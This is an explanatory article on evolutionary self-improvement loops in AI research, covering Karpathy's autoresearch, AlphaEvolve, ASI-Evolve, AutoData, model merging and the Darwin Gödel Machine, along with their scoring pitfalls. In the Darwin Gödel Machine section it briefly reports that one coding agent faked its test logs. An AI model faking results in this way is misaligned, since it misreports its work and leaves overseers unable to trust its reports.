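# Evolutionary self-improvement loops in automated AI development and post-training research

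## What an evolutionary self-improvement loop is

An evolutionary self-improvement loop is an automated system that makes many variants of an AI agent, a training recipe or a model, tests them, keeps the better ones and builds the next variants from those. Most such systems date from 2025 or later, when language models became good enough at programming to write the variants. Some already run on commercial products. For example, *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes running these loops for twelve weeks in Amazon's book recommendation pipeline.

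### Models, training and tests

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts step by step. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. All training after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as sums or coding exercises, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Weight merging computes new weights from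 several existing models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models. A recipe is the data, code, settings and order of stages used to turn a starting model into a trained one.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, wrote *nanochat* (2025), a small codebase that runs the full sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluation on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). According to the software developer Simon Willison, the model in the original version pretrains on about 24 gigabytes of web text, then trains on 568,000 conversations, multiple-choice questions and school maths problems, and finishes with supervised fine-tuning on 21,400 examples. About $100 of rented computing time produces a model with 561 million weights that can hold a simple conversation.

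A model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it do work, developers wrap it in a harness, which is code that gives the model prompts, tools, memory and a search procedure. The model and harness together make an agent. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call the harness a scaffold and sort self-improvement methods by whether they change the model's weights or the scaffold. Scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to undo than weight changes. A researcher agent is an agent that proposes and runs experiments inside a loop.

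The loop also needs tests. A development score guides the search, while a held-out score comes from tests that the agents cannot see. A loop that tries hundreds of variants on the same questions will keep some that happen to suit those questions, so its development score tends to be too high.

### The four steps

Call each variant under test a candidate. An evolutionary loop does four things with candidates. Variation makes a new candidate by changing an existing one, its parent. Evaluation runs the new candidate and gives it a score. Selection decides which candidates to keep, and which of those to modify next. Inheritance means that later candidates start from the kept ones and carry their changes forward. In pseudocode:

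```
archive = [starting candidate and its score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent    = choose(archive)                 # selection
    candidate = modify(parent, past results)    # variation + inheritance
    score     = evaluate(candidate)             # evaluation
    if worth_keeping(score, archive):           # selection
        store candidate and score in archive

return the best candidate in archive
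```

The archive is the set of candidates that may become parents. Much of the difference between real systems is in `choose` and `worth_keeping`. A strict loop keeps a single candidate and replaces it only when another beats it. A more permissive loop also keeps weaker candidates, in case one of them later produces a better one.

Inheritance is the easiest step to overlook, because variation, evaluation and picking a winner are already a search. Without inheritance, though, that search doesn't accumulate anything. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also treats inheritance as a separate component, alongside what the system updates, the feedback it gets and the control that outsiders keep over it.

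A small example shows the benefit of inheritance. Suppose a loop searches for a better post-training recipe, and the starting recipe produces a model that answers 60% of the development questions correctly. (All numbers here are hypothetical.) The researcher agent writes four variants of the recipe, keeps the best, and then writes four variants of that one.

| Recipe | Parent | Change | Development score |
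|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 60 |
| A | Start | add worked solutions to maths problems | 63 |
| B | Start | halve the learning rate | 59 |
| C | Start | remove very short answers from the data | 61 |
| D | Start | train on the data twice | 57 |
| A1 | A | remove very short answers from the data | 65 |
| A2 | A | double the number of worked solutions | 62 |
| A3 | A | add a reinforcement learning stage | 64 |
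| A4 | A | average the last three checkpoints | 63 |

The loop keeps A after four trials and A1 after eight. A1's lineage, or chain of ancestors, runs from Start through A, so A1 contains both changes. Eight one-change variants of the starting recipe could not have included A1. After twenty successful rounds, a candidate can contain twenty changes that nobody planned together.

The same mechanism carries mistakes forward. If each score comes from a fresh draw of 500 questions, then at around 60% correct its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If four variants make changes that have no effect, the best of them will still score a little over two points too high on average, because it is the luckiest of four draws. Recipe A's three-point lead is therefore weak evidence, but every later recipe in the example builds on it. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes a loop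 for improving recommendation systems, calls this problem the "KEEP ratchet". Each kept change becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so a gain that nobody could reproduce can spread into later results and look like progress. A held-out test of Start and A1 at the end would show how much of the five-point gain was real.

### What a language model adds

Evolutionary search over programs is decades old. Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, evolved small programs by randomly swapping and mutating fragments of their code. Ren and colleagues trace a parallel line of work to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal to evolve learning procedures as well as solutions. They argue that these methods stalled because they had to search enormous spaces of assembly-like code or raw weights. Newer systems use language models to write the variants. *Stateless Language Agents*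 (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that put model-written programs into an evolutionary loop, starting with FunSearch and continuing with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which evolves algorithms, and its open successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 applied the idea to coding agents that rewrite their own code.

More edits are worth testing when a language model proposes them. A random change to a training script usually breaks it. A language model can read the script and the log of past experiments, then propose coherent changes, such as a deeper network with a smaller batch so that it still fits in memory. How much this helps depends on the model. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, had several models edit the same training script. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed to produce valid code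 in 87–94% of its trials. Among four other models, one with 0.8 billion weights had 19% of its trials run out of GPU memory and ended about where it had started. The share of trials that ran out of memory was 12% for a model with 27 billion weights, and 3% and 5% for two frontier models of early 2026.

A language model's proposals are sensible but biased towards certain ideas, unlike random mutations. Ferreira and colleagues also ran an agent that could only pick values for 14 settings. The average distance between its consecutive trials was 0.057, against 0.413 for a standard statistical method, and it finished almost where it had started. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) provides further evidence of this bias. It added an outer loop that wrote new search rules for the agent, some of which forced it into directions it would otherwise avoid. This improved the score about five times as much as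 the plain loop did (0.045 against 0.009), though the larger figure varied a lot between repeats.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known small loop is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), released in March 2026, which many later papers use as their test bed. It has three files that matter. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and the agent must not change it. The second, `train.py`, holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-text instructions, which the human writes. The agent edits `train.py`, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, reads the score, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

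The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb. It measures how well the small model predicts text that it did not train on:

$$\text{bpb} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here B is the length of the text in bytes, and p is the probability the model gave to each token t that came next. Lower is better. Because the formula divides by bytes, the agent can change the vocabulary size without distorting the comparison. The word "validation" can mislead because, although the small model never trains on this text, the loop uses it to choose every edit, so val_bpb is a development score for the loop as a whole.

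Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported the results that made the project famous. Over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, or about 3%. Karpathy then applied those changes to a larger model and cut its training time by 11%. According to a tutorial, *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the time nanochat needs to match the ability of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and a later entry brought it to 1.65. In one overnight run of 126 experiments, val_bpb fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, tried the loop on an internal model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

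The transfer to the larger model is the most informative of these results. The loop chose changes by a five-minute score on a small network, so some of what it found could have been specific to that set-up. The 11% saving on a different network, by a different measure, shows that much of it also works elsewhere.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning of machine learning systems that large companies had used for years. He replied that older methods for searching over network designs were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up online.

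Ferreira and colleagues ran an experiment on the dispute. They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, such as network depth and learning rates, and let classical tuning methods search over them. Other runs used a language model, either to pick values for the same 14 settings or to edit the code freely. Every method got 24 hours of GPU time and three seeds (repeats that differ only by chance), and all started at about 0.991.

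| Method | What it can change | Mean best val_bpb |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES plus Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

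These results largely support the critics. With the models of early 2026, free code editing roughly tied with TPE, a statistical method from 2011 that has no built-in knowledge of neural networks. The gap between them was 0.0002, far smaller than the variation between seeds. The best result came from Centaur, a hybrid in which a language model is given the internal state of a classical optimizer and overrides some of its proposals.

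But the comparison lasted only a day, and the agent could edit anything while using the simplest possible search. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) suggests that this search was part of what limited the agent. Its rerun of Karpathy's original loop started at 1.0069 and levelled off near 0.9767 after about 255 experiments. A more elaborate search method on the same schedule reached 0.9342, a reduction 2.4 times as large, and the paper attributes the gains to the program changes that the search retained. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because, as Karpathy's documentation warns, the amount of training that fits into five minutes depends on the hardware. Still, the improvement is several times what any method achieved by tuning the 14 settings, which is hard to explain unless open-ended code editing finds improvements that tuning a fixed list of settings can't.

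### Cases at the border

Hyperparameter search is the method most similar to these loops, and some forms of it are evolutionary while others are not. (Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate.) A grid search lists every combination of a few values in advance, runs them all and reports the best. It has variation, evaluation and a kind of selection, but it is not evolutionary because it has no inheritance. The results of the first forty-nine trials have no effect on the fiftieth. Random search also lacks inheritance, so it is not evolutionary either.

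Methods that learn from earlier trials are harder to classify. TPE builds a statistical model of where good and bad settings lie and draws its next trial from the promising region. Later trials use information from earlier ones, but none is a modified copy of an earlier trial, so it seems more natural to call this model-based search. CMA-ES is called an evolution strategy, and it follows the four steps. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre moves towards the settings that scored well, so each new candidate descends from a blend of the better old ones.

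CMA-ES and autoresearch therefore differ in the space they can search. CMA-ES can only adjust the 14 settings it was given, so it cannot add another, rewrite the optimizer or detect a bug. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* makes the same distinction between AutoML, which picks from a predefined space, and agents that modify arbitrary code. One of the paper's two systems falls between these categories, because its agent edits settings and model architecture but leaves the rest of the script alone.

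Autoresearch has no population, only one current script and one challenger at a time. *Rehearse* (2026) therefore calls it a greedy loop and reserves "evolutionary" for systems with archives of scored programs. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), which applies Karpathy's pattern to chemistry software, uses the word more broadly, describing its run as evolution from a starting program. The broader usage is better because all four steps are present, with the kept script serving as the parent of the next, and researchers in evolutionary computation have long studied the case of one parent and one child as the (1+1) evolution strategy.

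With that small archive, the loop can lose useful edits. It discards an edit that worsens the score, even if that edit would have improved the score in combination with a later one, and it has no second lineage in which to keep it. Karpathy described his version as a single agent on a single path, and he wants the next one to resemble a research community more than a lone PhD student.

In the system of Zhang and colleagues, every agent starts each task with a blank memory, and nothing from the agents' conversations is kept. The harness stores the candidate programs and their results, and new agents work on the retained programs. The loop is evolutionary because programs are passed down, even though no agent remembers earlier work.

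Conversely, a loop could delete every candidate after each round and pass on only advice about what to try next. Such a loop may well improve over time, but the four-step definition excludes it because every candidate starts from the same original and none has a parent.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes an autonomous post-training system from Amazon that barely qualifies as evolutionary. The system starts every round from the same untouched workspace and carries forward a written search policy, but never the winning recipe's files. It still qualifies because the policy specifies settings for later candidates to adopt, so they inherit settings that worked. If the policy listed only dead ends and topics to explore, the system would not qualify.

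### How much "self" there is in it

Definitions of "self-improvement" differ widely in how closed the loop must be. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires autonomy, meaning that no human annotates or corrects while the process runs, and continuity, meaning that each round builds on the results of earlier ones. This definition still allows outside components such as teacher models and automatic graders. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) allows both a narrow reading, in which a model rewrites its own weights, and a broad one, in which it helps produce a better successor by improving the training pipeline and the deployment system.

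Recursive self-improvement is a stronger claim, because the improved system must also become better at producing further improvements. Autoresearch does not meet this requirement. As Kahn points out, the agent tunes a different and much smaller model, and after 700 experiments the agent itself is exactly as capable as before. *Optimizing the Optimizer* is even further from recursive self-improvement. It had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each spend 66 hours trying to speed up a program that relaxes molecules into stable shapes. This is evolutionary program search without any self-improvement, since a faster molecule program does not improve either model.

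Wu and colleagues argue that repeated optimization does not by itself establish recursive improvement. They find that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, have improved how they produce later ones. Whether a loop can do the latter depends largely on what it can edit. A loop that edits a small model's training script doesn't change the model acting as researcher, but one that edits an agent's code, or the recipe for the next model to serve as researcher, could in principle affect how it produces later changes.

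## What the loop changes: training code, architectures, data and weights

What a loop edits determines which improvements it can find and how much compute each test takes. A loop that speeds up training code can make training cheaper, and a test may take only seconds, but the trained model will be no more capable for the same amount of training. A loop that edits the training data can change what the model learns, but it has to train a model to test an edit properly. Most loops, apart from those that rewrite an agent's harness, edit one of four things: training code, the model's architecture and learning algorithm, its training data, or its weights.

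### Training code: AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that evolves whole programs. The user marks the blocks of code the agent may change and supplies an `evaluate` function that returns one or more scores. In each round, the harness takes a parent program from a database, along with several other past programs as inspiration. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as a research paper. A language model replies with search-and-replace edits, each quoting an exact passage of the current code and giving its replacement. The harness applies the edits, runs `evaluate` and stores the new program with its scores. The database keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one design.

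AlphaEvolve first runs each new program on a small test that catches faulty code, and the program reaches the harder tests only if it does well on the easier ones. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of model-written programs, so each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it can use around 100 hours of computing time to test a single program.

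AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution to AI training was speeding up a kernel, a low-level program that runs on an accelerator chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. It splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size, scoring each candidate by the kernel's measured running time on Google's TPU chips. It used half of the matrix shapes collected from real users to guide the search and held out the other half for testing. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search could not make the kernel's results wrong, because tile size only affects how the chip divides up the work.

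The 23% kernel speedup cut training time by only 1% because the kernel takes up a small share of that time. If a kernel takes up a share *f* of training time and becomes *s* times as fast, total time falls by *f*(1 − 1/*s*). With *s* = 1.23 and a fall of 1%, *f* is about 5%, so even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only about 5% of training time. Large savings from this kind of search therefore need many separate successes. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% in a model that Google runs at scale, and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's data centres. Its removal of unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit counts for less, because other design software independently found the same redundancy.

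When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of earlier successes, AlphaEvolve's results on two mathematical problems were clearly worse. One program that AlphaEvolve evolved to find faster ways of multiplying matrices took 15 successive edits, which changed the optimizer, the loss function and the range of settings to try.

Google has since extended AlphaEvolve's use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. The system also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, where earlier efforts had taken months of human work. In July, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release. One customer example is the payments company Klarna, which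 doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and also improved the model's quality. That run tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes, the same pace as Karpathy's autoresearch. Google sells the product and chose these examples, so they show that large gains are possible on commercial code but not how often customers get them.

### Architectures and learning algorithms: ASI-Evolve

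A change to the architecture or the learning algorithm produces a different model, so a loop can score it only by training something. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, built a system for such slow and noisy tests. Each round has four stages:

- **Learn.** The system draws past candidates from its database and looks up related notes in a "cognition base", a store of ideas and known pitfalls taken from human papers.
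- **Design.** A language model writes a new program and a short statement of the reasoning behind it.
- **Experiment.** The system runs the program, with quick checks and time limits to stop bad candidates early.
- **Analyse.** A second language model role, the Analyzer, reads the full logs and writes a compact report, which later rounds can retrieve.

The cognition base and the Analyzer are the main additions to AlphaEvolve's design. Xu and colleagues tested what each contributes by removing them one at a time on a geometry problem, packing 26 circles into a square, with three runs per version. The search started slowly without the cognition base but eventually recovered. When the Analyzer was removed instead, the search started well and then stalled for long stretches. A computer can score this problem almost instantly, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds when a test takes hours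 of training.

The architecture search looked for a better form of linear attention. In a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a compressed memory instead, and its computation grows in proportion to the length. The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed linear attention model. Over 1,773 rounds, the system trained candidates with about 20 million weights and scaled the promising ones up to 340 million, where 105 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues then trained five of these at 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average scores for the two human designs and for the two evolved designs with the highest overall averages.

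| Architecture | 10 tests used in the search | 6 other tests | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet (evolved) | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet (evolved) | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |

The paper's main result is that the best evolved design scores 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. But most of this gain comes from the ten tests that guided the search. FusionGatedFIRNet leads DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those tests and by only 0.25 on the other six, where a second training run could plausibly reverse the lead. The evolved designs may also be slower in practice than their theoretical compute requirements suggest, because the system writes attention mechanisms without the optimized kernels that make human designs fast.

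Xu and colleagues traced 51.7% of all the designs to the literature in the cognition base and 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments, while the other 10.1% were new ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, 44.8% came from earlier experiments and 6.6% were new ideas. So the search mainly recombined known mechanisms, and it got better at this as its own results accumulated.

For learning algorithms, the baseline was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples a group of *G* answers to each question and gives answer *i*, with reward *rᵢ*, the weight

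$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Over 300 rounds, the system tested new algorithms on a model with 4 billion parameters, and ten beat GRPO. When Xu and colleagues moved up to a model with 14 billion parameters, three were significantly better in every domain they tested. The largest gains are on small tests. The best algorithm raised the score on AIME 2024 from 20% to 31.67%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four problems. Its gains on two larger sets, 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 5.0 on OlympiadBench, are better evidence of a real improvement.

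One of the evolved algorithms replaces GRPO's weight with an average over pairs of answers:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \tanh(r_i - r_j)$$

When each reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as is usual in maths training, every term in the sum is 0 or ±0.76, and the formula simplifies to a constant times *rᵢ* − mean(*r*). This is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a change that human researchers had already published in 2025 as Dr. GRPO. The evolved algorithm has other parts, such as randomly ignoring some of the tokens that would most affect the update, so it is not simply a copy. Still, a loop can rediscover a known idea in an unfamiliar form, which a benchmark score won't reveal.

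### Data: AutoData

Changes to the data can matter more than changes to the code. When nanochat's developers switched to another web-text dataset, NVIDIA's ClimbMix, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 27%. The code edits from Karpathy's two-day run had reduced it by 11%.

ASI-Evolve also has a data loop, which does no training during the search. The system writes instructions for cleaning a category of web text and applies them to 500 sample documents. A language model then grades 50 before-and-after pairs from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues applied the winning instructions to 672 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC, another NVIDIA dataset, which left 504 billion. They then trained models with 3 billion weights on the raw and the cleaned text. The cleaned text raised the average over 18 benchmarks from 40.17 to 44.13, which is 1.7 points above the best existing alternative, the human-made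 dataset DCLM, at 42.42.

The gain over the raw data is also concentrated in four multiple-choice tests (MMLU, CommonsenseQA, MedQA and MedMCQA), which account for 88% of it. The model trained on raw text scored close to random guessing on all four. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 27.5%, while the model trained on cleaned text scored 46.1%. Some of the gain may come from learning to handle the multiple-choice format rather than from knowing more, especially since scores on several other tests fell slightly.

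*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) puts training inside the loop. Its agent writes a selection function, a program that chooses 14.4 million documents from ClimbMix's 553 million. The function can use each document's length, repetitiveness, topic, format and perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for a small language model to predict. The system then trains a proxy, a small model that stands in for the large one, on a sample of the chosen documents. The proxy has 125 million weights and takes about ten minutes to train on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Because single runs at this size are noisy, the system trains four proxies per candidate function and varies only the seed. A search of 200 candidates takes about 130 GPU-hours.

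The function with the best validation score picks a third of its documents at random. To pick the rest, it sorts the remaining candidates into groups of three and keeps one from each, usually the one with the highest quality score. That score favours varied wording, moderate length and predictable text. Predictability counts for less when the wording is repetitive, since boilerplate would otherwise score too well. The style of the solutions depended heavily on the language model that wrote them. GPT-5.5 used this kind of small-group comparison in 91% of its functions, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never did and mostly set quotas for each type of document.

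Meng and colleagues checked whether gains on the proxy carry over by training larger models on the selected data, without repeating the search. They tested one function that the loop had tuned on val_bpb, the measure of text prediction that autoresearch also uses, and another tuned on CORE, an average over 22 language tasks. The table shows val_bpb (lower is better) for both functions and for a random sample of ClimbMix.

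| Model size (weights) | Random sample | Tuned on val_bpb | Tuned on CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million (proxy) | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

The gains in val_bpb are small, and at 1.3 billion weights neither function beats random selection. The function tuned on val_bpb beats random selection by 0.0009 on the proxy and is slightly worse than it at 897 million weights. The paper reports a significant advantage up to that size, but at 537 million and 897 million weights the better result comes from the function tuned on CORE, which is clearly worse than random on the proxy. A developer who looked only at the proxy's val_bpb would have discarded that function. The CORE scores at 1.3 billion weights are more encouraging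 (0.2727 for the function tuned on CORE, against 0.2609 for random), but Meng and colleagues found none of the CORE gains statistically significant.

Random selection is an unusually strong baseline here because the validation text comes from ClimbMix itself. A random sample of ClimbMix therefore resembles the validation text, and any selection rule makes the training data less similar to it. This probably helps explain why three human-designed selection methods did worse than random selection at every size, and it may also be why both evolved functions still choose a large share of their data at random. A messier starting dataset would leave more room for improvement, but these results give little reason to trust a ten-minute proxy to choose data for a model ten times its size.

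### Weights: population-based training and model merging

A loop can also treat trained networks as candidates. The best-known early example is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It trains many copies of a network in parallel, each with different settings. At intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of copies that are doing badly with those of a copy that is doing well, changes the copied settings slightly at random, and continues training.

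A child inherits its parent's weights, so it does not need to repeat the parent's training. The whole search therefore takes about as long as one training run, although it uses one machine per copy. It also produces a schedule for each setting rather than a fixed value. A lineage might begin with a high learning rate and end with a low one because different values performed best at different times. The method only adjusts settings that a human has listed in advance, so it cannot find new kinds of change.

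Evolutionary model merging searches for the best way to combine models that already exist. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI described it in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They began with three models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One was good at Japanese and the other two at maths in English. In simplified form, layer *l* of the merged model is

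$$\theta^{(l)} = \theta_0^{(l)} + \sum_k \lambda_k^{(l)} \left(\theta_k^{(l)} - \theta_0^{(l)}\right)$$

where θ₀ holds the base model's weights, θₖ holds those of the *k*th fine-tuned model, and λ sets how much of that model's fine-tuning to add. The candidates are sets of λ values. CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Ferreira and colleagues ran against language models, proposes the values, and each merged model answers a set of maths questions in Japanese to get its score.

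On a separate test of 250 Japanese maths questions, the three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%. None of the originals had been trained to do maths in Japanese, so the search combined two skills that no single model had both of. A second kind of search left the weights unchanged and evolved the path that data takes through the layers of the different models. It reached 36.4% by itself, and the two methods together reached 55.2%.

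A test in this loop takes only the time needed to average some weights and answer the questions, far less than a training run. But the search can only recombine what existing models have learned. The models also normally need the same architecture and a common base, because otherwise weights at the same position have different functions and averaging them produces nonsense. Merging therefore works best as a quick last step after other methods have produced good checkpoints. The researcher agents in Athanor, an autonomous post-training campaign, use it as one tool among several.

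### Why cheap retries disappear at larger sizes

A-Evolve-Training, Amazon's autonomous post-training system, tests full recipes on a model with 30 billion weights. Shi and colleagues compare the cost of these tests with that of experiments on models with about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They describe the cost ratios as illustrative estimates, not measurements.

| Part of the research | GPT-2-size experiments | Post-training at 30 billion weights | Estimated ratio |
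|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas to choose from | Mostly architecture and optimizer settings | Also data construction, training method, loss, data mixture and checkpoint choice | 10 |
| Running one trial | Minutes, with one short codebase | Long runs on clusters of H200 GPUs | 1,000 |
| Allocating trials | Feedback in minutes, so wide sweeps are affordable | Feedback in hours or days, often noisy | 100 |
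| Infrastructure | One script on one GPU | Many GPUs, storage, evaluation and failure recovery | 100 |

The ratio of 1,000 for running a trial is the most important and the least certain. A thousand times five minutes is about three and a half days, which fits with feedback arriving in hours or days. But the same comparison also includes training runs of several weeks, and a three-week run would make the ratio about 6,000, even before counting the extra GPUs. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for a typical trial, because the whole campaign took four rounds over "multiple weeks".

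At this price, a loop can no longer repeat a run to find out whether a gain was luck. Suppose that scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, and that a new recipe is truly better by δ. If a loop runs each recipe *n* times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For the true gain to be twice that error, the loop needs

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

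If the gain is as large as the typical variation between seeds, this comes to eight runs of each recipe, or sixteen in total. Those runs take 80 minutes on one GPU if each lasts five minutes, but eight weeks on a cluster if each lasts three and a half days. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Small improvements, which are most of what Karpathy's loop found, therefore take a lot of cluster time to confirm at the larger size.

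Failed ideas also matter more when each experiment takes longer. Nearly all the experiments in Karpathy's two-day run failed, but this hardly mattered because each took only five minutes. A-Evolve-Training ran eight candidates per round, one of which repeated the baseline to measure noise, so it could explore only 28 variations in four rounds.

A loop can use such a budget more efficiently by predicting results before running experiments. The search method in *Large Discovery Models*, which improved on Karpathy's loop, fits a statistical model to past results to estimate each new candidate's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then runs only the candidates that look promising or informative. Alternatively, a loop can test candidates on a smaller model, as AutoData and ASI-Evolve do. This carries an additional risk in post-training, because reinforcement learning with checkable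 rewards needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. A recipe that works at 30 billion weights can therefore look useless on a smaller model that never gets an answer right.

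## Archives of agents and the choice of which to modify next

When a loop can try only a few dozen candidates, it matters a lot which one it modifies next. The obvious choice is the best one so far, which is how SICA, the system described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), works. SICA keeps an archive of its past versions and rates each one by its benchmark score, speed and cost. The highest-rated version then uses the archive to choose an improvement and writes the next version.

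Like autoresearch, a loop with this rule can miss useful changes that lower the score at first. Suppose a coding agent solves 40% of its test tasks. One edit improves its prompt and raises the score to 44%. Another edit replaces its file-editing tool with a more precise but buggy one, and the score falls to 36%. Fixing the bug would raise the second agent's score to 52%, but a loop that always edits the best candidate will keep working on the one with the better prompt. Researchers call a candidate like the second agent a stepping stone.

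Going back to weak candidates also leaves fewer tests for the best candidate's children, and most weak candidates are worse starting points. A loop that keeps them therefore needs a rule for how often to return to them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can write such proofs for a real AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system evolves coding agents, which fix bugs and add features in existing software. The language models inside the agents stay frozen, and only the harness around them evolves.

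A run starts from a single agent with two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each of 80 iterations then produces one new agent:

1. **Choose a parent** from the archive, by a formula that weighs its score against the number of children it already has.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
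3. **Edit the code.** The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements the request in its own code, which produces the child.
4. **Test the child.** In the SWE-bench runs, the child first tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. **Admit it to the archive** if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

In the paper's main description, each parent analyses its own logs, but in the experiments o1 analysed them because it reasoned better than the other models available. o1 also saw the hidden tests for the failed task, so information from those tests reached the loop and the benchmark results are development scores. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no answers copied into the agents' code, although in a separate experiment one agent faked its test logs.

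The parent-selection formula gives each agent *i* a weight based on its score αᵢ, between 0 and 1, and its number *nᵢ* of children that can still edit code:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

The chance of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor in the weight rises steeply with the agent's score, and the second falls with each working child. The following example applies the formula to an invented archive of four agents.

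| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 5 | 0.047 | 0.167 | 0.008 | 2% |
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 28% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.134 | 37% |
| C | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 33% |

A loop that always edits the best agent would choose A every time. With this formula, the loop is more likely to choose B or C, because A has already had four working children. If A had none, its chance of being chosen would be 66%. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance, so the loop can return to an old branch.

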